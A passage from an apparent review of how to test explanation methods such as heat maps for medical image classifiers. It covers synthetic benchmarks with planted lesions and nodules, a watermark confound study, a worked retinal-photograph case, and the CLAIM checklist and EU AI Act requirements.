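Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, deal with the problem by separating ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model. To get ground truth about the model, they remove one part of the image at a time, as in occlusion, and measure that part's importance by the change in the classifier's output.

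This approach comes from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with exchangeable beaks, wings, feet and tails. When the software removes a wing, it draws the background behind it instead of leaving a grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the classifier is unlikely to react to the removal itself. The importance values remain valid even if the classifier is inaccurate.

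Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as covering one diseased lung at a time, so the researcher also has to remove parts together.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial bright patches to real magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) slices of about 1,000 healthy adults. The patches resemble white matter hyperintensities, a type of lesion common in ageing brains.

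The lesions came from random noise, which the researchers blurred and turned into separate blobs. They sorted the blobs by compactness, which depends on the area A and the perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA / p²

A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a strip six times as long as it is wide 0.38. Blobs above 0.8 counted as regular and those below 0.4 as irregular. Each slice received three to five lesions, either all regular or all irregular, and the classifier had to tell which. Oliveira and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what a correct heat map of a healthy brain should mark, which is a problem for the more natural task of telling healthy brains from diseased ones.

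This choice makes it likely that a classifier will use only some of the lesions, because all the lesions in a slice have the same kind of shape and one is enough to give the answer. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the classifier relies on one, a faithful map scores only a little over 0.25. The heat maps in the study generally missed some of the lesions. This could be a fault of the attribution methods, or the classifiers may not have used those lesions. Since the original slices still exist, a researcher could find out by removing the lesions, singly and together, and recording the classifier's output.

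The study was mainly about pre-training, which means training a network on another task before the one of interest. One version of the network had learned to classify everyday photographs, and the other to tell men's brain scans from women's. Oliveira and colleagues then retrained larger or smaller parts of each network on the lesion task. All the networks except those with the least retraining were right more than 90% of the time.

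The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans consistently had heat maps that matched the lesions better. With little retraining, those pre-trained on photographs had worse maps for every attribution method. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that leftover patterns for objects such as cats and dogs disturb the maps. It is also possible that a network that has kept its filters for photographs really does respond more to the folds of the brain. Its maps would then be worse at finding lesions but no less faithful to what the network uses.

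Scores for individual heat maps also ranged from very good to very poor, even for accurate networks and on 2,371 images that every network classified correctly. A good average score therefore does little to help a clinician judge the heat map for a single scan.

### Planting the reasons for a diagnosis

A radiologist who calls a lung nodule suspicious can give reasons, such as its spiky outline. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds both the diagnosis and the reasons for it into its test images. The software draws abstract grey nodules with six attributes: roundness, spikes, edge sharpness, size, brightness and internal structure. Internal structure is present or absent, and the other attributes range from 1 to 5. A rule uses the attributes to assign each nodule a class from 1 to 5.

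Part of the rule depends on the combination of shape and internal structure. An oval nodule without internal structure gets two extra points, and a round one loses two. Internal structure reverses this effect. The researchers can change one attribute, keep everything else in the image the same, and check whether the classifier's answer changes according to the rule.

With 1,800 training images, all five classifiers got at least 95% of the classes right. They followed most of the attributes correctly, but none fully learned the combined rule. They captured the effect of roundness only for nodules without internal structure. Accuracy may still have been so high partly because Gallée and colleagues count an answer as right if it is off by one. Under this scoring, a program that always answered 3 would be counted as right for every nodule in classes 2, 3 and 4.

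The software also saves a mask for each attribute. The mask for spikes covers only the spikes, and the mask for edge sharpness is a ring around the border that is wider if the edge is soft. Researchers can therefore test a heat map for "spiky" separately from one for "sharp edge", which they couldn't do with only an outline of the whole nodule. For size and brightness, Gallée and colleagues assume that the entire nodule matters, although a classifier could predict brightness from a few pixels.

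The attributes can also test explanations other than heat maps. Two of the classifiers explain an answer with a training image that is supposed to share an attribute with the patient's nodule. The attribute matched, again within one point, in 86% to 100% of cases.

Their summary measure, the Trust Index, is less useful. It is the class score, P, minus the ratio of the average attribute score to P. A value near zero should mean that the two scores agree, and a negative value that the classifier recognises the attributes but hasn't learned the rule. A network trained on 100 images had a class score of 0.828 and an index of −0.225. These figures imply an average attribute score of about 0.872, only 0.04 higher than the class score. The division exaggerates the gap, and a plain difference would be easier to interpret.

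Gallée and colleagues say that the dataset can't replace tests on real images and that performance on it may not carry over to patients. Because the planted rule is simple, a classifier that learns it may still fail on real images, though failure to learn it is a warning sign.

### Learning the look of a lesion from yes/no labels

Anyone who draws artificial lesions has to decide what they look like. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) let a network learn this from the data. Their method, LLIFT, takes a healthy brain scan and paints a lesion inside a box the user chooses.

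One version is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real images of the diseased class. The generator's output is

new image = (1 − m) × healthy image + m × painted image

where m is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. Every pixel outside the box therefore stays exactly as it was. In training, the GAN receives healthy images, diseased images and randomly placed boxes, but no information about where the lesions are.

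A discriminator given only the whole image tended to overlook small lesions, and one given only the box lacked the surrounding anatomy needed to judge them. Wilming and colleagues therefore give the discriminator both the full image and a copy with the box blanked out. In a diseased image from the dataset, the randomly placed box usually misses the lesion, so the lesion is visible in both versions. In a generated image, blanking the box removes everything the generator painted and leaves a healthy scan. The generator can compensate only by painting a convincing lesion in the full image.

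The other version adapts Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained image generator. The researchers train it on diseased images with a box hidden in each, taking the boxes from lesion masks shuffled between images. Because it uses these masks, this version needs more than yes/no labels. A shuffled box often covers healthy tissue, so the generator may also learn to fill boxes with ordinary brain tissue. This could be one reason some of its boxes contain holes or normal-looking structures instead of lesions.

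Both versions of LLIFT learned from the artificial lesions of Oliveira and colleagues, so they have only imitated blurred noise so far. Wilming and colleagues say the next step is to imitate real disease.

They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that a network trained on photographs computes from them:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

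Here μ is the average of the features in a set, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. The two versions work at different resolutions, so their values can't be compared.

| Comparison | GAN version | Diffusion version |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and other healthy images | 27.87 | – |
| Healthy and diseased images | 41.75 | 5.84 |
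| Generated and diseased images | 41.69 | 7.61 |
| Generated and healthy images | – | 4.78 |

By this measure, the GAN's images are as far from the diseased images as healthy images are, and the diffusion version's images are slightly further away. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that, taken at face value, the GAN's result shows no improvement over healthy scans. But they argue that the unchanged background dominates the measure because the box is small, and that the lesions look clearly pathological.

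The first two rows of the table weaken this argument. The diseased images are also healthy scans with a few small lesions added, but they are much further from healthy images (41.75) than two sets of healthy images are from each other (27.87), so the measure appears to detect small lesions. If the GAN had copied the lesions well, the distance between its images and the diseased images should have been closer to 28, although a different number or size of lesions could also keep that distance high. Wilming and colleagues suggest measuring only the edited area or using a separately trained classifier. Either would be more informative.

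A benchmark needs a classifier that can learn the difference between the two classes. The lesions don't strictly need to be realistic, since their location is known either way. Wilming and colleagues evaluated the images only by FID and by eye, so using LLIFT as a benchmark still requires training a classifier on its images and scoring the heat maps. The box is also larger than the lesion inside it, so a heat map that marks an empty corner of the box would count as correct.

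The GAN version is attractive for datasets such as CheXpert because it needs only yes/no labels. However, it learns whatever separates the classes, so if it were trained on X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, it might add a chest tube. The box would still show where the label information is, so it could be used to test a heat map, but the result would not be a realistic pneumothorax. Training is also unstable and depends on the random starting values.

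### A watermark on cats and dogs

A bright planted lesion may attract a heat map simply because it is bright. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a pale, translucent watermark to some of the photographs and trained networks on three versions of the data:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it helps to predict the label.
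- **Balanced:** half of each class has it, so it says nothing about the label.
- **No watermark:** the networks never see it in training.

The AUCs show that the confounded networks used the watermark as a shortcut.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
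| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. If heat maps show what a network has learned, this ratio should be clearly higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of the training data.

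R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains, puts numbers on this.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε variant | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ variant | 54% | 3% | 17% |

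The watermark's role in training had a consistent effect in the expected direction, but the effect was far too small to recognise in a single heat map, so a user who sees the watermark highlighted can't tell whether the network relies on it to name the animal.

The researchers also trained new networks on the same pictures stored with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. These networks were about as accurate as the earlier ones, but gradient SHAP and the ε variant now gave the watermark less importance than would be expected from its surroundings. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three settings, as expected, because a baseline of zero means black in one format and white in the other. Deconvolution and the αβ variant still favoured the watermark, probably because they respond to its edges.

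A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The importance of the brightness values rose and fell with the test image's brightness for every method except deconvolution.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visually striking features drive these heat maps far more than anything the networks have learned. The comparison between confounded and balanced training supports this well, because the AUCs show that those networks differed in how they used the watermark. The high ratios for the no-watermark networks are weaker evidence. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.847 on the confounded set, so the unfamiliar watermark changed their predictions, and a faithful map should mark it to some extent. To test whether a map marks the watermark because it is striking or because it affects the prediction, a researcher could remove the watermark from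 each picture and compare the change in the prediction with the importance on the map.

The R² values also depend on the design. The share of test images with the watermark ranges from none to all, while the watermark's link to the label changes only from a 50/50 split to an 80/20 one. A stronger shortcut might have had a clearer effect. Yona and Greenfeld found clearly different maps, but their networks had entirely different tasks.

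### Whether this happens on clinical images

The watermark study used no medical images. It tested five explanation methods at their default settings, on small networks with three convolutional layers and pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. It didn't test Grad-CAM, which may behave differently because it doesn't score individual pixels.

There are still reasons to expect similar effects. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions in MRI often stand out from surrounding tissue, as do cancer cells under the microscope, so a heat map that marks them may be right only because they are conspicuous. They warn that artificial lesions may also make attribution methods look better than they are, and ask for planted features that blend into the background. The warning applies to the bright patches in Oliveira and colleagues' scans.

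On a chest X-ray, an explanation method that favours bright structures would tend to highlight a chest tube whether or not the classifier uses it, and to miss a pneumothorax, which is dark. A highlighted tube would therefore be a reason to test whether the classifier relies on the tube, but not proof that it does. DeGrave and colleagues treated the highlighted left and right markers in their COVID-19 study this way.

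The reversed colours also matter in hospitals, because Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. If two developers train the same network on the same patients, one in each format, their classifiers might be equally accurate but produce different heat maps. Developers can check for this by training on both formats and comparing the maps.

A researcher could easily run a direct clinical version of the experiment by adding a faint tube to X-rays in the three proportions that Clark and colleagues used, training a classifier on the yes/no labels, and including Grad-CAM among the explanation methods tested. Adding a dark feature of the same size would show whether brightness matters more than the link to the disease.

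### Sixteen benchmarks without a winner

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed 16 image benchmarks with planted answers, most of them not medical. The benchmarks covered 32 explanation methods, and the best method varied from one benchmark to another. The review attributes this variation to differences in the network and dataset. It also notes that some methods never came first, but this is weak evidence against them because many were tested in only one or two benchmarks.

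Eleven of the 16 work only with their own images, so a hospital can't apply them to its data. The other five use images from existing datasets, mostly by joining several into a mosaic. For example, a researcher could put two X-rays with a pneumothorax and two without into a 2×2 grid, run the classifier on the grid, and measure what fraction of the heat map's total value falls on the two positive X-rays. A random map would score about 0.5. Unlike the other designs in this section, this mosaic needs only yes/no labels and no retraining, so it can test heat maps from the classifier the hospital uses.

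However, the score measures only whether the map picks out the right X-ray, not where in that X-ray the evidence is. If the classifier detects chest tubes and the map marks them, the score is still high. A grid of four X-rays is also unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may behave differently on it than on a single X-ray.

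## Which explanation methods can be tested with which data

Most of the tests described so far are for heat maps. Developers also explain classifiers with similar training images, named signs of disease, altered images and written reasons. Each type of explanation implies something different about the classifier, so testing it requires different data. Besides image-level labels and expert regions, attribute annotations are useful. They record the visible signs in an image, such as "haemorrhage: yes" or "spikes: 4 out of 5", usually without their location.

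| Explanation | Labels only | Labels plus expert regions | Labels plus attribute annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Whether the map depends on the learned weights; whether removing the marked areas changes the prediction | Whether the map agrees with the visible disease | Whether the classifier fails when a sign or shortcut is absent, an indirect check on the map |
| Explanations built into the architecture | Whether the parts add up to the prediction, and both tests for heat maps | Whether the parts with the most evidence lie on the disease | The same indirect check as for heat maps |
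| Prototypes | Whether removing a prototype changes the predictions | Whether the matched areas lie on the disease in both images | Whether both images share the sign that is supposed to link them |
| Named concepts | Whether the score called "haemorrhage" affects the prediction | Whether covering outlined haemorrhages lowers that score | Whether the score agrees with the haemorrhages that experts recorded |
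| Counterfactual images | Whether the edit changes the prediction | Whether the edit changed the diseased area and left the rest alone | Whether the edit changed the intended sign and no other |
| Written explanations | Whether the final answer is right; whether the text changes with the image | Whether the text gives the right location | Whether the text names the signs that are present and no others |

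Several tests in the "labels only" column don't even use the labels. These tests can show that something affects the prediction, but not that a score called "haemorrhage" measures haemorrhages.

### Built-in explanations and prototypes

A built-in explanation comes from the calculation that produces the prediction, so a researcher can check the arithmetic on any dataset. Angelakis's small transformer scores image patches at two depths and averages the scores at each depth. The logit is 0.25 times the first average plus 0.75 times the second, and he found no error when he added up the parts.

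The displayed map is less exact than the underlying sum. At each depth, the software uses an exponential function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and then combines the two sets of shares with the same weights. This preserves the order of the patches within each depth, but the combined map may not preserve it, contrary to what Angelakis writes. Suppose one patch scores 10 at the first depth and 0 at the second, and another scores 0 and 3. The first patch contributes more to the logit (2.5 against 2.25) but gets a smaller share of the map (0.29 against 0.71). A researcher should therefore run the deletion test on the displayed map even if the underlying sum is exact.

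A prototype model explains a prediction by showing a stored training example that resembles the patient's image. With only yes/no labels, a researcher can remove the example and see whether predictions change, but can't tell whether the two images are alike in the way the explanation indicates. Gallée and colleagues could test this on their artificial lung nodules because they knew every attribute. Their match rates of 86% to 100% are less impressive than they look, because ratings within one point counted as a match. On a five-point scale, 13 of the 25 possible pairs of ratings differ by at most one point, so random pairs would match 52% of the time if all ratings were equally common.

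### Named concepts

Concept explanations use clinicians' terms. A concept bottleneck model first scores each named sign and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is applied to a classifier that has already been trained. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes how the researcher collects images with and without a sign, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal values. The linear classifier gives a direction in those values along which the sign increases. The TCAV score is the share of cases in which moving in that direction raises the prediction.

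Both methods need someone to record which images show the sign, and neither guarantees that the concept is named correctly. If all the example images of haemorrhages came from one camera, the direction might represent the camera rather than the haemorrhages. The TCAV score would still be high if the prediction rose along that direction. Automated versions search for groups of similar image segments without named examples, but an expert still has to work out what each group shows.

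Attribute annotations can also locate a fault. Gallée and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model and an ordinary network, ResNet-50, on different numbers of artificial nodules. The last column in the table isn't in their paper but follows from their Trust Index and the class score.

| Training images | ResNet-50, class score | Concept bottleneck, class score | Concept bottleneck, average attribute score |
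|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.828 | 0.478 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.86 |
| 1,800 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.99 |

With 500 images, the concept bottleneck model recognised the attributes fairly well but got half of the classes wrong, so the fault was mainly in the step from attributes to class. A researcher with only class labels would have seen the score of 0.498 but could not have known which step had failed. The same one-point tolerance inflates the attribute scores, and Gallée and colleagues did not tune the models extensively. The comparison shows how to diagnose a fault, but it does not show that concept models are worse in general.

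Real data of this kind are scarce. Gallée and colleagues point out that experts have to annotate the attributes by hand. An earlier attempt to mark attribute regions automatically in real lung nodules covered only two of eight attributes.

### Written explanations

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can answer a question about an image and give reasons for its answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that these reasons may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. It recommends judging them separately on clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image, and faithfulness.

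Checking whether a written explanation is accurate requires a record of the signs of disease in each image and their locations. For example, a model given a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, might output "Disease. There are several haemorrhages in the upper left." If the label is "disease", the answer is correct, but the photograph may show fatty deposits in the lower right and no haemorrhages.

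Researchers can partly test grounding without annotations by mirroring the photograph. "Upper left" in the model's answer should then become "upper right", while descriptions such as "towards the nose" should stay the same. The mirror image of a left eye looks much like a right eye, so the altered picture is not very unusual for the model. A model can word its answer differently each time it runs, so researchers also need several answers to the unaltered photograph for comparison.

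To test faithfulness, the researcher can paint out the haemorrhages and run the model again. If the text still mentions them, it wasn't based on what the photograph shows. If the answer stays "disease" but the text now cites something else, the model may have had other evidence, or the text may be giving reasons for an answer the model reached in another way. Painting out the other signs of disease as well would help to distinguish these two possibilities, but someone has to find those signs first.

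Testing whether explanations are clinically useful requires clinicians, and few have taken part so far. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a finding that user studies in medical imaging averaged 8.3 participants, with a maximum of 21. They found two larger studies, with 60 and 77 participants, but only one that combined written and visual explanations, and it had five physicians. They therefore set out to compare visual, written and combined explanations with at least 30 medical professionals. Such a study can show which format helps people or which they prefer, but not whether a text is faithful. A persuasive text may score well even when it is false, so the cases should include some in which the model is wrong.

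### How often papers test their explanations

In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos (2026) reviewed 371 papers published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Among the other 193, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on mixed methods and 10 on quantitative measures. At most 84 of the 371 papers (23%) therefore used a quantitative measure, assuming that all the mixed-methods papers included one.

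*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites an older review of 490 radiology studies from January 2016 to January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one study used a formal measure of their quality. The two reviews selected papers differently, so the higher recent figure is weak evidence of progress.

Tests with people are also rare outside medicine. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of explainable AI papers include evidence from a human evaluation. That figure comes from a keyword search, which may miss papers that mention such a test only in the main text.

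### How annotation selects what researchers study

Researchers can compute a localisation score only for diseases that someone has already outlined on the images. For chest X-rays, these are often the ten findings in CheXlocalize, which exclude pneumonia and two rare groups of findings. A method can therefore do well on CheXlocalize without having been tested on pneumonia, one of the diseases for which developers most often build classifiers.

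Retinal studies often use IDRiD, a dataset in which experts outlined four signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The signs are haemorrhages, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), and two kinds of pale spots called hard and soft exudates. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained yes/no classifiers on another dataset and used 54 outlined IDRiD photographs to test the heat maps, keeping only the 49 that the classifier labelled correctly.

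One study compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient. One of the study's measures was the Dice coefficient, twice the area where two regions overlap divided by the sum of their areas.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice, all four signs together | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Peak inside any outlined sign | 6 of 49 | 8 of 49 |
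| Peak inside a haemorrhage | 4 of 49 | 5 of 49 |
| Peak inside a microaneurysm | 0 of 49 | 1 of 49 |

These scores are low, but small samples make them imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 49 runs from about 5% to 25%. If the signs covered 5% of a typical photograph, Grad-CAM's score would be barely distinguishable from chance. The maps were also coarse 16×16 grids, and each cell covered 14 by 14 pixels, far larger than a microaneurysm at that resolution.

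The result also depends on which signs are chosen. Abnormal new blood vessels mark the most advanced stage of diabetic retinopathy, but they are not among the four signs, so a heat map that correctly highlighted them would count as a miss.

Other diseases have no natural outline. Fluid can spread through both lungs, and a reader asked to mark it might outline the lungs. If the lungs filled 40% of the image, randomly chosen points would have a hit rate of 0.40. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A difference between scanners can affect every pixel. For problems like these, a researcher learns more by changing the heart's size or the image's contrast and measuring how the prediction changes than by drawing a region.

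The cancer papers suggest a similar pattern, although they don't prove its cause. Nearly 70% of the studies Fotopoulos reviewed are on breast, lung or brain cancer, and he links this to how common and deadly these diseases are. But the review includes 56 studies of brain tumours and only five of colorectal cancer, which is much more common. This is partly because the review covers only radiology, and doctors usually find colorectal cancer with a camera or under a microscope. The supply of public scans with outlined tumours may also contribute.

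Of the 305 papers that explained a finished model, 163 used visualisations, seven used text and six used examples. Only seven of all 371 papers used concept-based, prototype-based or causal designs. The shortage of attribute annotations probably contributes to this imbalance, but heat maps are also popular because they take only a few lines of code.

### A worked case with 5,000 retinal photographs

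In a hypothetical case, a developer has 5,000 retinal photographs, one of each eye from 2,500 patients. Each photograph is labelled only "disease" (diabetic retinopathy) or "no disease", and 1,500 are labelled "disease". The developer trains a network on the photographs from 2,000 patients and gets an AUC of 0.93 on the 1,000 photographs from the other 500. The developer wants to publish the classifier with Grad-CAM heat maps. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

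The developer first reads the records, which takes an afternoon, to find out whether each label describes an eye or a patient. In Verma and colleagues' training data, both eyes had the patient's label, so some photographs labelled positive may show a healthy eye. A heat map can't mark the disease in those photographs.

The developer then counts the labels by camera. If two cameras each took half of the photographs, and 45% of one camera's photographs are positive compared with 15% of the other's, a rule that used only the camera would have an AUC of 0.68. So the developer calculates the classifier's AUC for each camera. If both are near 0.5, the classifier has learned little except which camera took the photograph, and the developer stops until better data are available. The developer also stops if all the positive photographs came from one camera, because no score from this dataset could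 then show whether the classifier detects the disease or the camera.

The weight randomisation check takes an hour. The developer randomises the classifier's weights and measures how much the top 10% of each new map overlaps with the top 10% of the original map. The baseline is the overlap between different patients' maps, because all retinal photographs are round with black corners. If the overlap after randomisation stays far above that baseline, the developer should stop using this attribution method but can keep the classifier.

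**Removing the highlighted areas** takes an hour or two, and free software can do it. Idiap Research Institute's *Saliency Generation and Analysis (classification)*, the manual for one such package, describes a version that fills the removed pixels with an average of their surroundings. A local average suits this case because it erases a small red dot without leaving a grey square.

The developer compares three rankings: one from the patient's own map, one from another patient's map and a random one. For 300 positive photographs and ten removal steps, this takes 9,000 runs of the classifier. If the patient's own map does no better than another patient's, it shows at most which areas such maps usually highlight, and the developer shouldn't offer it as an explanation of an individual prediction.

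A noise test would also take little effort, but it is easy to pass. Angelakis added slight noise to his images and compared the maps from before and after. The random maps he used as a control had a cosine similarity of 1.000, while the occlusion maps scored only 0.908.

Testing the attribution method on planted dots of known size takes a few days. The developer adds dark red dots to a random half of the 3,500 negative photographs and trains a new network to detect them. Repeating this with dots 3, 8 and 15 pixels wide shows how small a sign the method can locate. If the maps can't locate 3-pixel dots that the network detects reliably, there is no point in paying someone to outline microaneurysms of that size. If the maps locate dots no better than an edge filter does at any size, the developer should choose another method before paying for outlines.

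Paying ophthalmologists to outline the signs of disease in the photographs takes several weeks. It is worthwhile only if the earlier checks went well and the paper will claim either that the maps show where the disease is or that the classifier relies on visible signs of it. If two ophthalmologists each need ten minutes per photograph, 150 photographs take 50 hours in total.

A sample of 100 photographs may be enough to estimate one overall hit rate. At a hit rate of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.10 with 100 photographs and 0.07 with 200. Claims about each sign need more photographs, because not every photograph shows every sign. Only 26 of Verma and colleagues' 49 photographs had outlined soft exudates, so if the developer's sample is similar, 200 outlined photographs would provide about 106 for that sign. The developer should draw the sample at random from the positive test photographs,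 including those that the classifier got wrong.

If that is too expensive, an ophthalmologist could tick which of the four signs each photograph shows. At one minute each, 200 photographs would take less than three and a half hours. Researchers can't use the ticks to score a heat map, but they can use them to find which signs the classifier misses and to test named concepts.

Once the outlines exist, the developer can also use them without the heat maps. The developer can replace the outlined signs with the colour of the surrounding retina and compare the effect on the prediction with that of equally large changes elsewhere. This takes almost no extra work and directly tests whether the prediction depends on those signs, which is more important to know than the hit rate.

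The table gives invented results and the sentence that each would justify in a paper.

| Check | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Records | "The AUC was 0.92 for one camera and 0.91 for the other, so recognising the camera does not explain the overall AUC of 0.93." |
| Random weights | "Randomising the weights changed the maps about as much as switching to another patient." |
| Removal | "Replacing the areas that the map ranked highest lowered the prediction faster than replacing random areas or those from another patient's map." |
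| Planted dots | "In a separate network, the map's peak cell contained the planted dot in 81% of images with 15-pixel dots and 22% of images with 3-pixel dots." |
| Outlines and heat maps | "The map's peak fell inside an outlined sign in 45% of 150 photographs (95% confidence interval 37% to 53%), compared with 12% for a fixed map and 85% for a second ophthalmologist." |
| Outlines and removal | "Replacing the outlined signs lowered the average prediction from 0.88 to 0.31, and replacing equal areas of healthy retina lowered it to 0.85." |

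If the hit rate were poor, the developer could still write, based on the removal test, that the prediction depends on the highlighted areas, but not that those areas show the disease.

### What CLAIM asks for

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) lists what authors should report. The original 2020 version already included explanation methods and how authors had validated them. The current version has 44 items (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024). A panel of 72 physicians, scientists, editors and statisticians helped revise it.

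Under Item 31, authors who use explanations should describe the method, give the parameters and "describe how these methods were validated in the current study". For the retinal maps, the parameters would include the network layer and any threshold. The item doesn't require a particular test or a minimum result, so an author could satisfy it by reporting that an ophthalmologist looked at ten maps and found them convincing.

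If a study uses expert outlines, the paper should also report how many people drew them, their qualifications, the instructions they were given, how much they disagreed, and the possible errors in the outlines. It should explain the size of the test set and say whether images of one patient appear in more than one part of the data. If software extracted the labels from reports, the paper should describe how.

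CLAIM recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" because an expert's label may be uncertain. This advice fits outlines of vague findings particularly well. CLAIM also discourages the word "validation" as ambiguous, although its item 31 covers how authors "validated" their explanations. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by naming the test they ran.

A good overall score on the checklist is weak evidence about a study's explanations. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 dental review, found that the studies it covered met 73.3% of the CLAIM items on average, but only one reported explanation methods. CLAIM's developers didn't design it as a scoring system, and item 31 doesn't apply to a study that offers no explanations.

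### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the system's performance and limitations, human oversight and log keeping. The review finds no requirement for a specific explanation method. A provider therefore doesn't have to include a heat map, but one that does has good reason to list the heat map's known failures among the system's limitations.

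The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but the review notes that this right doesn't cover medical devices, so a patient can't use it to demand an explanation of how a classifier read a particular photograph.

The obligations for high-risk medical devices don't apply yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems have to comply from 2 December 2027.
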